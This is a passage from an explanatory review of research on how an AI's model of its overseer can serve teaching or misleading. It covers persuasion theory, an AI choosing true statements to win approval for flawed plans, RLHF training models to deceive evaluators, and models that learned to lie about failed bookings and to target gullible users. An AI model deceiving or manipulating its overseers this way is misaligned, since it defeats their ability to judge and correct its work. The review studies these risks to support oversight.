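She would now approve the flawed plan even if she required 85% confidence. If she expected the AI to report 95% of faults, her confidence would reach 97%. So the more honest she thinks the AI is, the more it can gain from leaving something out. It can use its estimate of her trust, which is part of its second-order model, to predict when an omission is likely to succeed.

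### Persuading someone who knows the method

The reviewer in that example goes wrong because she trusts the AI too much, but knowing how it chose its statements would not be enough to protect her. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows why with the example of a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so without evidence she acquits everyone. The prosecutor may design the investigation however he likes, but he must report the result honestly.

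If the investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30 of the 100 defendants. Instead, the prosecutor designs one that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. When the result points to guilt, the defendant is guilty exactly half the time, which is enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60 defendants, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

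The judge is no better off, because she now reaches the right verdict for 70 defendants (30 guilty and 40 innocent), the same number as if she had acquitted everyone. Bayes' rule requires only that her beliefs match the real rate of guilt on average. The prosecutor can still choose how to spread those beliefs across cases, and he does it so that as many cases as possible just reach her threshold for conviction.

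The same arithmetic applies to the reviewer. Suppose half of 100 plans are flawed, and the AI designs a check that passes all 50 sound plans and 40 of the 50 flawed ones. A plan that passes has a 50/90 (55.6%) chance of being sound, just above her threshold. She would therefore approve 90 plans even though she knows that half of the 100 are flawed. Her problem is that the AI designed the check, not that she has a weakness as an evaluator, and she would do better if she could choose the check herself.

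An exploiter needs to know her threshold accurately to do this. If she required 60%, she would reject all 100 plans, and the AI would have to let its check catch 17 flawed plans instead of 10 to win her approval for the rest. *Algorithmic Persuasion Through Simulation* (Harris, Immorlica and colleagues, 2023) studies a persuader who doesn't know enough about his audience. Before choosing a policy, he can make a limited number of queries to a simulator that predicts how the listener will behave. The paper gives an efficient method for choosing the queries that make his persuasion most effective. A simulator that predicted what an overseer would misunderstand could help an honest explainer in the same way.

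These models make strong assumptions about both sides. *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (2015) assumes that the sender commits to a policy in advance, and that the receiver knows that policy and reasons perfectly about it. Little's (2023) overview of formal models of persuasion also considers only fully rational audiences. The agent with the three statements made no such commitment. It chose what to tell the reviewer when it already knew the plan was flawed, and she could only guess how it chose.

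### Treating silence as bad news

A sceptical reviewer could assume that an AI would share good news, and so treat its silence as bad news. Economists have studied this strategy in *disclosure games*, in which the sender cannot lie but may leave things out. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) defines a message as a set of possibilities that includes the true one. For example, the sender may say "at least one check passed" if three passed, but not if none did.

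Suppose the AI can prove how many of three safety checks a plan passed, and that the reviewer considers 0, 1, 2 and 3 equally likely. If the AI stayed silent whatever the result, she would expect 1.5 passes on average, so an AI whose plan passed two or three would do better to prove it. Silence would then imply zero or one, so an AI whose plan passed one would want to prove that too. The reviewer can therefore treat silence as proof that the plan failed all three. Economists call this *unravelling*. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) gives the classical result, which goes back to work from the early 1980s, that the sender (here, the AI) voluntarily reveals everything.

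If that worked on AI systems, the reviewer would not need the AI to be honest, as long as she was suspicious and had some way to verify its claims.

Approval decisions make this harder, because the reviewer can only say yes or no. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) explains that when a receiver has only a few actions, unravelling can stop early. Suppose the reviewer approves a plan if she expects it to have passed at least 1.9 checks. AIs whose plans passed one, two or three checks could all tell her "at least one check passed". These plans passed two checks on average, so she approves them all, including the plan that passed only one. The AIs with better plans have no reason to say more, since they already have her approval. She could avoid this by always demanding the exact number, but she would have to know what to ask for.

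Scepticism also works less well when she can't tell whether the AI has anything to disclose. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), unravelling fails when the receiver is unsure how much evidence the sender has and the sender can't prove that it has no more. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) traces this line of work back to the 1980s. An AI that never tested what happens after a deletion may give her the same explanation as one that tested it and found a fault. If she assumes the worst, she will reject sound plans from AIs that have nothing more to report.

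The reviewer's position is even worse if she doesn't know what the AI could have told her. If it has never occurred to her that a stored copy could bring back a deleted message, she won't notice that the explanation leaves this out, so she can't treat the omission as bad news. Game theorists call this *unawareness* and distinguish it from uncertainty, in which a person knows the possibilities but not which one is true. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025) credits Heifetz, Meier and Schipper with a 2021 analysis of how unravelling fails in such cases.

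The sender can then benefit from keeping quiet. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) analyzes a case where a principal offers contracts without having thought of every kind of agent she might face. One agent does better by accepting one of her contracts than by making her aware of what she has overlooked.

General suspicion would not help the reviewer much. If she assumed that every plan had a fault she hadn't thought of, she would distrust good and bad plans alike, because the explanation of a sound plan wouldn't mention such a fault either. She would need someone to tell her which faults are possible. An AI with a good user model could list them for her, but it would also know which ones she would never ask about.

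### No switch to inspect

In all these models, an engineer can see the system's objective. The rescue robot's algorithm requires edits to be true, and DUBIOUS has a number for each observer, so anyone can check the number's sign. A language model that drafts explanations has no such number written into it, and its choices come from training.

The models also assume a complete list of possibilities, such as a plan being sound or flawed. In *Bayesian persuasion*, a LessWrong post that shares its title with Kamenica and Gentzkow's article, an economist new to AI alignment doubts that anyone could list every possible state of the world in most real cases. A real user model also won't contain exact probabilities for each statement. The formal results show that the same knowledge can serve either aim when a designer chooses the aim.

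Researchers can still look for an aim in the pattern of a system's choices. *Truthful AI* (2021) suggests a similar method for recognising lies by a system whose beliefs and goals are hard to read. The method is to imagine many slightly different situations and consider whether a false statement would change with the facts or with what benefits the speaker. The agent's three statements are all true, so none is a lie, but the same comparison can be applied to what an AI chooses to mention. If the plan was flawed, an honest explainer would switch from the test results to the fault, while an exploiter would still tell the reviewer that all tests passed.

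## What a user model adds to teaching and to misleading

The planning models show that the same user model can be used to teach or to mislead, but they don't measure how much it helps with each. Saha, Hase and Bansal measured both in *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?* (2023), using language models as teacher and student. Experiments with people have mostly studied persuasion, and several of the largest found that personal information made little difference.

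### A teacher that predicts its student

The main student was Flan-T5-Large, and its teacher was the larger Flan-T5-XL. Both are tiny by current standards. They worked on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that leave out the facts needed to answer them. One question is whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries. Answering it requires knowing that strawberries grow close to the ground and that repeated bending can worsen back pain.

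Without help, the student wrote out its own reasoning before answering and got 58.5% of the questions right, compared with about 50% for guessing. When the teacher intervened, its explanation replaced the student's reasoning, and the student only had to give the answer. These explanations supplied facts but did not state the answer. With one on every question, the student got 63.0% right. Explanations written by people raised that to 82%, so the student could benefit from good explanations but often didn't get them from the teacher.

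The researchers then limited the share of questions that the teacher could explain, which they called its budget. To spend it well, the teacher had to predict where an explanation would change the student's answer. It saw a few examples of the student's answers with and without help. It then imitated the student on each new question and estimated:

expected gain = student's confidence in the right answer with the explanation − confidence without it

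The teacher explained the questions with the highest expected gain first. The mail-program agent could prioritize explanations for a batch of changes in the same way. Suppose it expects the reviewer to judge one change correctly 40% of the time on her own and 90% of the time with an explanation. The expected gain is 50 percentage points, so it should explain that change. If she would probably judge another change correctly anyway, and an explanation might confuse her, it should not explain that one.

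With a budget of 20%, choosing questions this way raised the student's accuracy to 67.8%, about 7 points higher than choosing them at random. Accuracy peaked at 71.3% with a budget of 40%, which was 8 points higher than when the teacher explained every question. Beyond that peak, more explanations lowered accuracy, and explaining the last fifth of the questions lowered it by about 7 points.

The teacher's prediction of the student was far from perfect. When the student reported its true confidence with and without each explanation, its accuracy reached 76.6% at a 20% budget and peaked at 81.5%. When the teacher instead explained the questions it was itself most confident about, the student's accuracy at a 20% budget was 58.7%, almost the same as at the start.

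These gains depend on the teacher knowing the right answers, which lets it withhold any of its explanations that would lead the student to a wrong one. So some of the 7 points came from checking the explanations rather than from knowing the student. When Flan-T5-XL had to treat its own answers as correct, its advantage over random choice at a 20% budget shrank to about 2 points.

A stronger teacher depended less on having the answers. With a 20% budget, LLaMA-65B brought the much smaller LLaMA-7B to 66.2% accuracy without the answers and 66.5% with them, compared with 62.3% for random choice. This pair is more like an AI and an overseer who knows far less than it does.

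Knowing the student could even make up for knowing less about the subject. When Flan-T5-Large explained every question to the larger Flan-T5-XL, the student's accuracy fell from 68.1% to 61.9%. When it explained only the 60% of questions where it expected the most gain, the student's accuracy rose to 72.6%. This teacher also had the right answers, so the result doesn't show that a less capable AI could help an expert without them.

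### Reversing the ranking

Saha and colleagues tested whether a teacher could use its predictions to do harm. They reversed the order so that the teacher began with the questions where it expected its explanation to help least, including those the student would have answered correctly without it.

| Share of questions explained | Chosen at random | Highest expected gain first | Lowest expected gain first |
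|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.5% | 58.5% | 58.5% |
| 20% | 60.4% | 67.8% | 53.0% |
| 40% | 61.1% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| 60% | 61.0% | 71.2% | 50.8% |
| 80% | 64.3% | 69.9% | 53.4% |
| 100% | 63.0% | 63.0% | 62.5% |

At a budget of 60%, the student did no better than chance. The teacher probably didn't have to write anything false on purpose to cause this. Saha and colleagues do not state outright which explanations it used, but they tested deliberately false ones separately. The student's scores under the two rankings are also within a point of each other when the teacher explains everything, as they should be if the explanations were the same.

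The accuracy figures support this reading. A helpful teacher with a 40% budget leaves out the 60% of questions with the lowest expected gain. Explaining the other 40% raised accuracy by 12.8 points, but explaining every question raised it by only 4.5. Explaining the lowest 60% must therefore have lowered accuracy by about 8 points, to about 50%, and the measured figure was 50.8%.

With a fixed set of explanations, any ranking that identifies the best places to explain also identifies the worst, so the harmful result is not really a separate discovery. At a 20% budget, the helpful teacher finished 7.4 points above random choice and the harmful one 7.4 points below it. This supports the strong form of the dual-use claim for the decision of *when* to explain. Degrading the teacher's model of the student until its ranking was no better than chance would remove its ability to find either the best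 or the worst places.

Unlike the mail agent, which chose among three true statements, the teacher made honest mistakes in its ordinary explanations, and the reversed ranking selected for them. A teacher that never made mistakes would have had fewer ways to mislead the student, though it could still have used true but irrelevant facts to confuse the student.

The symmetry also depends on the explanations being fixed. The mail agent can write an honest account of a change to inform the reviewer and a misleading one to get the change approved. Knowledge of the reviewer may not improve both accounts equally, and the rankings can't test whether it does.

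### When to explain and how to phrase it

Saha and colleagues also personalised the wording of the explanations by having the teacher imitate human explanations that had turned this student's wrong answers into right ones. At a 20% budget, this added about 1.5 points for Flan-T5-XL's student, on top of the gain from choosing the questions well. It added 2.4 points for LLaMA-65B's student, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

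Even that small gain may have little to do with tailoring explanations to the individual student. One question was whether the actress Brooke Shields could succeed at the University of Pennsylvania. The ordinary explanation described her as an American actress and the university as a private Ivy League one, and the student answered no. The personalised explanation said that she had attended Princeton, and the student answered yes. Most readers would find the second explanation more useful. The researchers noticed the same pattern in other examples, where the personalised explanations were shorter, simpler and more relevant to the question.

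In a test of misleading wording, the teacher imitated plausible but false explanations, such as that strawberries grow high up on a tree. The student's accuracy fell by about 2 points compared with ordinary explanations. It stayed between 67% and 70% at budgets from 20% to 80%, well above the student's accuracy alone, partly because the teacher still chose the questions where it expected to help.

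For both teaching and misleading, choosing when to explain made a bigger difference than changing the wording. But the tests of wording were weak. A small model imitating a few false examples is not skilled at deception, and the personalised teacher imitated human explanations that had not been written for any particular student. The researchers also did not combine false explanations with the reversed ranking, and the combination might have done more damage than either alone.

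Another experiment tested whether what the student learned carried over to questions that hadn't been explained. Over five rounds, LLaMA-65B chose and explained ten questions, and the student, LLaMA-7B, then answered new ones without help. It got 61.6% right, compared with 57.9% when it had seen only questions and answers, and 53.9% when it had seen its own explanations. An overseer needs this kind of learning to judge the next change herself. This experiment had no misleading version, so the comparison between helping and harming covers only immediate answers.

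The biggest limitation is that the students were language models. A student had to reason from any explanation it received, while a human reviewer can disbelieve the agent, ask a question or open the file. The student also reached 81.5% by reporting its confidence as an exact probability, which a person can't do. The teacher was a model from the same family, which may have made the student easier to imitate than a person would be.

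### Giving a persuader personal information

Studies of persuasion test people instead of an AI student. They usually measure how far someone's opinion moves towards a position the AI argues for. This cannot show whether people can tell correct work from wrong work, but it can show whether knowing more about someone gives an AI more influence over them.

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of work on persuasion and deception, distinguishes several abilities that the term "user model" covers. An AI may reason about what a person believes, tailor its message to a profile of them, or ask them questions and remember the answers. Experiments have mostly tested profiles, which researchers can easily give to the AI or withhold.

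In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people take part in 600 short online debates, against either GPT-4 or another participant. In half the debates, the opponent received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to "astutely use this information" to make its arguments more convincing.

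The baseline for each comparison was a debate between two people who had no such information. When GPT-4 had the profile, the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with her opponent were 81% higher than in the baseline. Without the profile, they were 22% higher, a difference that was not statistically significant. Human opponents gained nothing measurable from having the profile.

The profile may not have made GPT-4 more persuasive. The original article concluded that personalised GPT-4 strongly outperformed the ordinary version, which depends on a direct comparison between the two. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reported in an *Author Correction* that they had miscalculated this comparison. They now estimate that the profile raised the odds by 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6% and a p-value of 0.07 instead of the published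 0.04. With 150 debates for each version, the data are compatible with a profile that has no effect and with one that doubles the odds.

Larger experiments have mostly found that tailoring messages to the reader has little or no effect. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, ran a randomised experiment in which GPT-4 wrote political messages for individual readers. Its messages changed opinions, but the tailored ones were no more persuasive than the generic ones, regardless of how many or which personal attributes GPT-4 used.

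They suggest that the best case for a policy may not depend on who is reading it. GPT-4's picture of what people in different demographic groups believe may also have been inaccurate, they suggest. If so, the experiment shows that a bad user model is useless but gives little evidence about a good one. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agree that their result does not rule out effective personalisation. They had used only demographic attributes, one model and one way of prompting it, and they expected later systems to do better.

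Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, reached a similar result in two studies on controversial issues in the United States. Neither messages customised to the reader nor interactive ones were clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

The most precise estimate comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 76,977 people in the UK talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The study used more than demographic information. Some models received the person's opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 and their written reasons for it. Others had been trained on conversations that came with these reasons and nine further items, including age, ideology, political knowledge, trust in AI and confidence in their opinion. In a third method, a separate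 model used all of this information to pick the most promising of several replies.

On average, personal information increased persuasion by 0.43 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). No method of using it added more than one point. The average condition moved opinions by 9.4 points, so personal information accounted for roughly a twentieth of the effect. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with only telling it to be persuasive. The persuasive effects of two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart.

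Other evidence, mostly about personality and psychology, suggests that tailoring does make messages more persuasive. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) describes four studies with 1,788 participants, in which messages that ChatGPT had matched to a person's psychological profile were significantly more influential than unmatched ones. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) warns that AI writing combined with software that infers personality could become a "manipulation machine" that needs no human input. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports that political ads tailored to personality kept their advantage even when pop-ups warned people about the targeting. A reviewer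 who knows that the agent has a profile of her may be no better protected than those people were.

These results need not contradict the larger studies. Personality may matter more than age or party, and a short advertisement has to use the right appeal because it has room for only one, while a persuader can try many in a conversation.

### Persuasion without a profile

An AI can be extremely persuasive without a profile of the person it is talking to. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with human experts in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems moved political opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for them and competed for cash prizes. The systems beat professional canvassers by 5.9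 points. In a separate test, canvassers raised charity donations from a £1 bonus by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised them by 21.3 pence.

These experiments did not compare AI with and without personal information, so they cannot show what a profile would have added. They do suggest that the AI's advantage over people came from the length and speed of its messages. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Its conversations still had about as many turns, so it had almost as many chances to learn about the person, but that wasn't enough to put it ahead.

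Other attempts to learn about the person did not seem to make persuaders more effective either. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues also told some models to use deep canvassing, which begins by drawing out a person's own views. These models were less persuasive than those told only to be persuasive. In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that human persuaders who relied mainly on stories, their partner's values or careful listening were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts.

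Making many claims may partly substitute for a user model. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest several reasons why more claims persuade more people, including that a longer list is more likely to contain the argument a particular person finds convincing. A persuader with 37 claims doesn't have to know which one that is. If this is right, knowing the individual should matter most when the AI has little space. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, which may explain why their estimate of the profile's effect is so much larger, if it isn't just noise. An agent also has little space when a reviewer reads only the first paragraph of its explanation.

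Making many claims also exploits a weakness that most people seem to share, so an AI can benefit from it without a profile of the user. In the 2026 study, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. False and true claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. The AI's advantage was somewhat larger with people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, against 5.4 for those who knew more), which is a bad sign for overseers judging work outside their expertise.

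When Hackenburg and colleagues told one large model to use fabricated information in the 2025 study, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. False explanations similarly had a small effect on Saha and colleagues' student, though in both cases the instruction changed what the models wrote only modestly.

When the researchers contacted people again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on their opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading is less reassuring for oversight, because a reviewer usually gives her verdict soon after reading the explanation and may never revisit it.

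### What the AI knew about the person

This evidence can be read in two ways. The first is that an AI that knows its overseer well can teach or mislead her far better than one that doesn't. The second is that most of the effect comes from general skill, such as knowing the subject, writing clearly and producing many arguments, and that information about the individual adds a little. Which reading is more plausible depends heavily on what kind of information the AI had.

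| Study | What the teacher or persuader knew | Difference it made |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Demographic attributes | No advantage found |
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic and political attributes | Odds of agreement up 49%, not significant |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Opinion and written reasons, with some methods also nine items such as ideology and political knowledge | 0.43 points more persuasion |
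| Matz and colleagues | Psychological profile | Significantly more influence |
| Carrella and colleagues | Personality | An advantage that survived warnings |
| Saha and colleagues | How the student had answered with and without help | About 7 points in either direction at a 20% budget |

For demographic information in political conversations, the second reading is much better supported. The 2025 study was large enough to detect even a small benefit, and the benefit it found was small. Salvi and colleagues' corrected result is too uncertain to outweigh that finding.

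There is less evidence on the effects of knowing how a person reasons. The 2025 study came closest among the studies of people, because the models could read why someone held her opinion. But her reasons for supporting a policy don't show which claims she would look up or what she would fail to notice. Similarly, the agent could have a demographic profile of the mail-program reviewer, such as her age and job title, and a note on why she likes the new design, without knowing that she never opens the storage code.

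Only Saha and colleagues gave the AI a record of successes and mistakes on the task itself, and they found by far the clearest effect. Their students were small models that could not question the teacher, so the result is a reason to run the experiment with people but weak evidence of how it would turn out. Political opinions also tend to rest on many considerations, so a single argument is unlikely to settle one, whereas a reviewer's approval can depend on one fact, such as the fault that brings deleted messages back. An AI that knows the reviewer won't look for that fact may need nothing else to get the approval.

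The two readings also overlap, because general skill includes knowing how people typically think, as GPT-4's success with Ross and Andreas's participants suggested. A persuader that piles up claims relies on a similar picture of the typical listener, even if nobody gave it one. The experiments withheld information about individuals, but the models kept what they had learned about people from their training data. They could also pick up clues during the conversation. In the 2025 study, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, perhaps partly because the model could adapt to the person's replies, although a conversation also has room for more arguments.

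The small value of a profile suggests that withholding one would remove little of an AI's power to persuade. It does not show that user models as a whole have little value. The persuaders in these experiments also worked from instructions that someone else had written, whereas a model trained on users' feedback could learn what wins approval without being given a profile or told to persuade.

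## How training on human approval finds evaluators' weaknesses

Developers train a model on human feedback by asking people to judge its answers, then adjusting it to give more of the kind they liked. But people sometimes like wrong answers, and the model can get better at producing those too.

### How a reviewer's mistakes get into training

The usual way to train a model on human approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes several outputs for a task, and people score them or pick the one they prefer. Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, so developers usually train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict them. The reward model then scores many more outputs, and training makes the main model more likely to produce outputs like those that scored well. An error that raters don't notice doesn't lower an output's score, and if the error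 makes the output look better, training reinforces it.

Suppose the mail agent writes two kinds of summary for flawed changes. 90% of the summaries describe the flaw, and the reviewer approves 10% of those changes. The other 10% open with the number of tests passed, and she approves 60% of those. The developers then train the agent to imitate the summaries of changes she approved. Out of 100 flawed changes, she approves nine with an honest summary and six with test counts, so test counts appear in 40% of the training examples. If the agent's next 100 summaries have the same mix, test counts appear in 80% of the summaries she approves, and in 96% a round later. Real training is more gradual, but the agent still doesn't need to know who the reviewer is or why she approves a change.

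Invented references are a real example. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that people can tell a sourced answer from one that merely looks sourced only if they check, and that feedback collection skips this laborious step. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a stand-in for the real goal while doing worse on the goal itself.

Fooling a reward model is easier than fooling a person. Older systems earned high automatic scores with barely readable summaries that any human reader would have rejected. Training can exploit an overseer only if the tricks that work on the reward model also work on her. They may well work, because the reward model learned from people like her.

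### Absorbed and represented weaknesses

The agent in this example has *absorbed* the reviewer's weakness, meaning that training rewarded habits that fit her blind spot. Another agent might *represent* her, meaning that it has information about what she checks and uses it to decide what to write. The definition of exploitation covers both. If a new reviewer doesn't share the weakness, the absorbed habits stop working, but an agent that represents its evaluator can adapt as soon as it learns who will judge its work.

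As long as nothing changes, the two may write identical summaries. Researchers therefore have to look for other signs:

| Observation | If the agent only absorbed the weakness | If it represents the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| A new reviewer ignores test counts | It keeps opening with them until it gets more training | It changes its summaries once it learns what she checks |
| Researchers give it a false belief about what the evaluator rewards | Its behaviour changes little | Its behaviour follows the false belief |
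| It can reach the files that contain the scoring method | It has no particular reason to look for them | It may search for them and read them |
| It writes out its reasoning | The evaluator need not come up | It may discuss what she will check, or do so without writing it down |

The first sign can mislead because an agent can seem to adapt to its reader while following fixed habits. For example, it might have learned one style for reviewers on the phone team and another for reviewers on the server team because each style won approval there. A better test is whether the agent adapts to new information about the evaluator that training never rewarded it for using.

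Researchers can also test methods of finding hidden objectives on a model whose objective they already know. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released such a model for this purpose in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. It exploits biases in reward models and conceals that it does so.

### More approval without more right answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people evaluate two small models before and after ordinary RLHF to see how the training affected the evaluators' judgments. One model answered questions about long texts by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Its 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The other model wrote Python programs. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to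 decide whether a program was correct and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

For question answering, the researchers tried two reward models: a general one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers, and a task-specific one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. There wasn't enough human data to train a reward model for programming, so the researchers first watched how their evaluators worked. The evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers used a crude model of them as the reward, rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark.

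| | Questions, general reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval rate | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last row covers only tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training. Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, so a developer watching the approval rate would have seen progress while the evaluators became worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. With the task-specific reward, they did worse than chance.

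The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness doesn't explain their mistakes. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, made more mistakes after the model was trained, which rules out a few gullible people as the cause.

The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and no longer contradicted itself partway through an argument. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and had fewer of the obvious slips that evaluators looked for first. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first one.

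Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict which tests people write. It would then have a representation of its evaluators' weakness, but the result could also occur without one. A model that learned to get simple cases right, because those earned the reward, would also pass most of the tests people write in ten minutes.

The researchers then trained the models with a better reward that depended only on whether the answer was correct or the program passed all the benchmark's tests. In a human evaluation on 160 of the tasks, correctness rose, and the share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose far less than before. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, taught the models to mislead. But because the new reward didn't depend on the arguments for the answers, those arguments were unconvincing, and evaluators often chose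 "unsure". Such a model would not much help an overseer who needs an explanation, which is one reason some researchers train explanations against a verifier that checks them.

The researchers also tried to detect the misleading programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. The probe worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger, but it did little better than guessing on the RLHF-trained model. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* warns against concluding from such a failure that the model had only absorbed the weakness and held no internal sign of misleading anyone. A probe made for one task may not work on another even if the model does represent the difference.

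### What happened with the full stories

The question-answering results now look less reliable. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, examined the code and found that during training the model saw only the first 482 tokens (word fragments) of each text, although the texts averaged about 5,000. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened texts did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the text. The trained model had therefore learned to give the same answer letter for almost every question and to defend it.

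Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but showed both models the full text. They also switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the texts again but kept the other changes, accuracy hardly rose above chance, although it no longer fell as the reward went up.

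Wen and colleagues replied that human evaluators realistically always have limited information. That reasonably justifies cutting the text for the reward model, which stands in for a rater who has no time to read the source, but it is a weaker justification for cutting it for the model being trained. Without the full text, that model had almost no honest way to earn a higher score. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a model can't find the right answers and its judge can't check its answers. An overseer may well face that situation with very hard tasks, but it isn't normal in RLHF.

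The critique has gaps too. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three setups, and without human evaluators, so we don't know whether people would accept more of the wrong answers the corrected model still gives. For programming, they only pointed out likely problems. The training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators struggled to read. They don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in production systems that learned from users' feedback, which they consider importantly different from paid raters' feedback.

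### Two users in a hundred

One of the critics, Micah Carroll, had already studied training on users' feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, they used the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as examples to follow and the bottom-rated sixteenth as examples to avoid.

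When every simulated user rewarded harmful replies, the model learned within a few rounds to give them. It learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded, because they couldn't see the error message and rated the lie highly. It told a pharmacist with a gambling problem that taking medicine from her pharmacy to sell was like "a temporary loan".

Few real users would reward advice like that, so the researchers reduced the share who did to as little as 2% in the therapy conversations. Background notes hinted that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and described the other users as independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and behave normally with everyone else.

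The model could also learn to target users from a clue unrelated to gullibility. In another version, half the users rewarded harmful replies, and only their favourite colour identified them, red for those users and blue for the rest. The model learned to exploit them faster than when their notes called them gullible. Williams and colleagues suspect that the word "gullible" had made it more careful at first. When the opening messages gave no clue, the model sorted users less accurately, using the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with others.

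The colour result fits an absorbed weakness, because a learned link between "red" and encouragement is enough to explain it. The model's written reasoning, which the researchers examined separately, is harder to interpret. There, the model sometimes showed a willingness to manipulate a user, but nearly always said this was for the user's own good. The researchers note that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

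A developer who reads a sample of conversations could easily miss this. If 2% of users get harmful replies, a random sample of 30 conversations has a 55% chance of containing none of them, and a sample of 100 has a 13% chance. If the share were one in a thousand, a sample of 100 would contain none about 90% of the time. Average scores don't help much, because they mix these few conversations with all the normal ones, and a standard test may not contain the clue that triggers the behaviour. When 2% of users were exploitable, the trained model's scores on tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) were no different from the original model's.

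The researchers tried two remedies. They first added ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data. This reduced the harmful behaviour only a little but improved the safety test scores, so the model looked safer than it was. They then had GPT-4o-mini filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions of the filter they tried worked best in every setting. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking conversations, the model stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. The researchers had given the filter the error messages and instructed it to treat hiding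 them as deception, but it still let many of these conversations through.

These users were language models with prompts that made some of them easy to exploit, so the study doesn't measure how many real users would reward such replies. The same behaviour appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues also say that users may be at more risk than paid raters, because a model usually has no information about the rater who will score its answer and can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. A user gives information about herself in every message, and the system may store it. An overseer who works with the same agent every day is more like a user than a rater in this respect.

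### Models that reason about their graders

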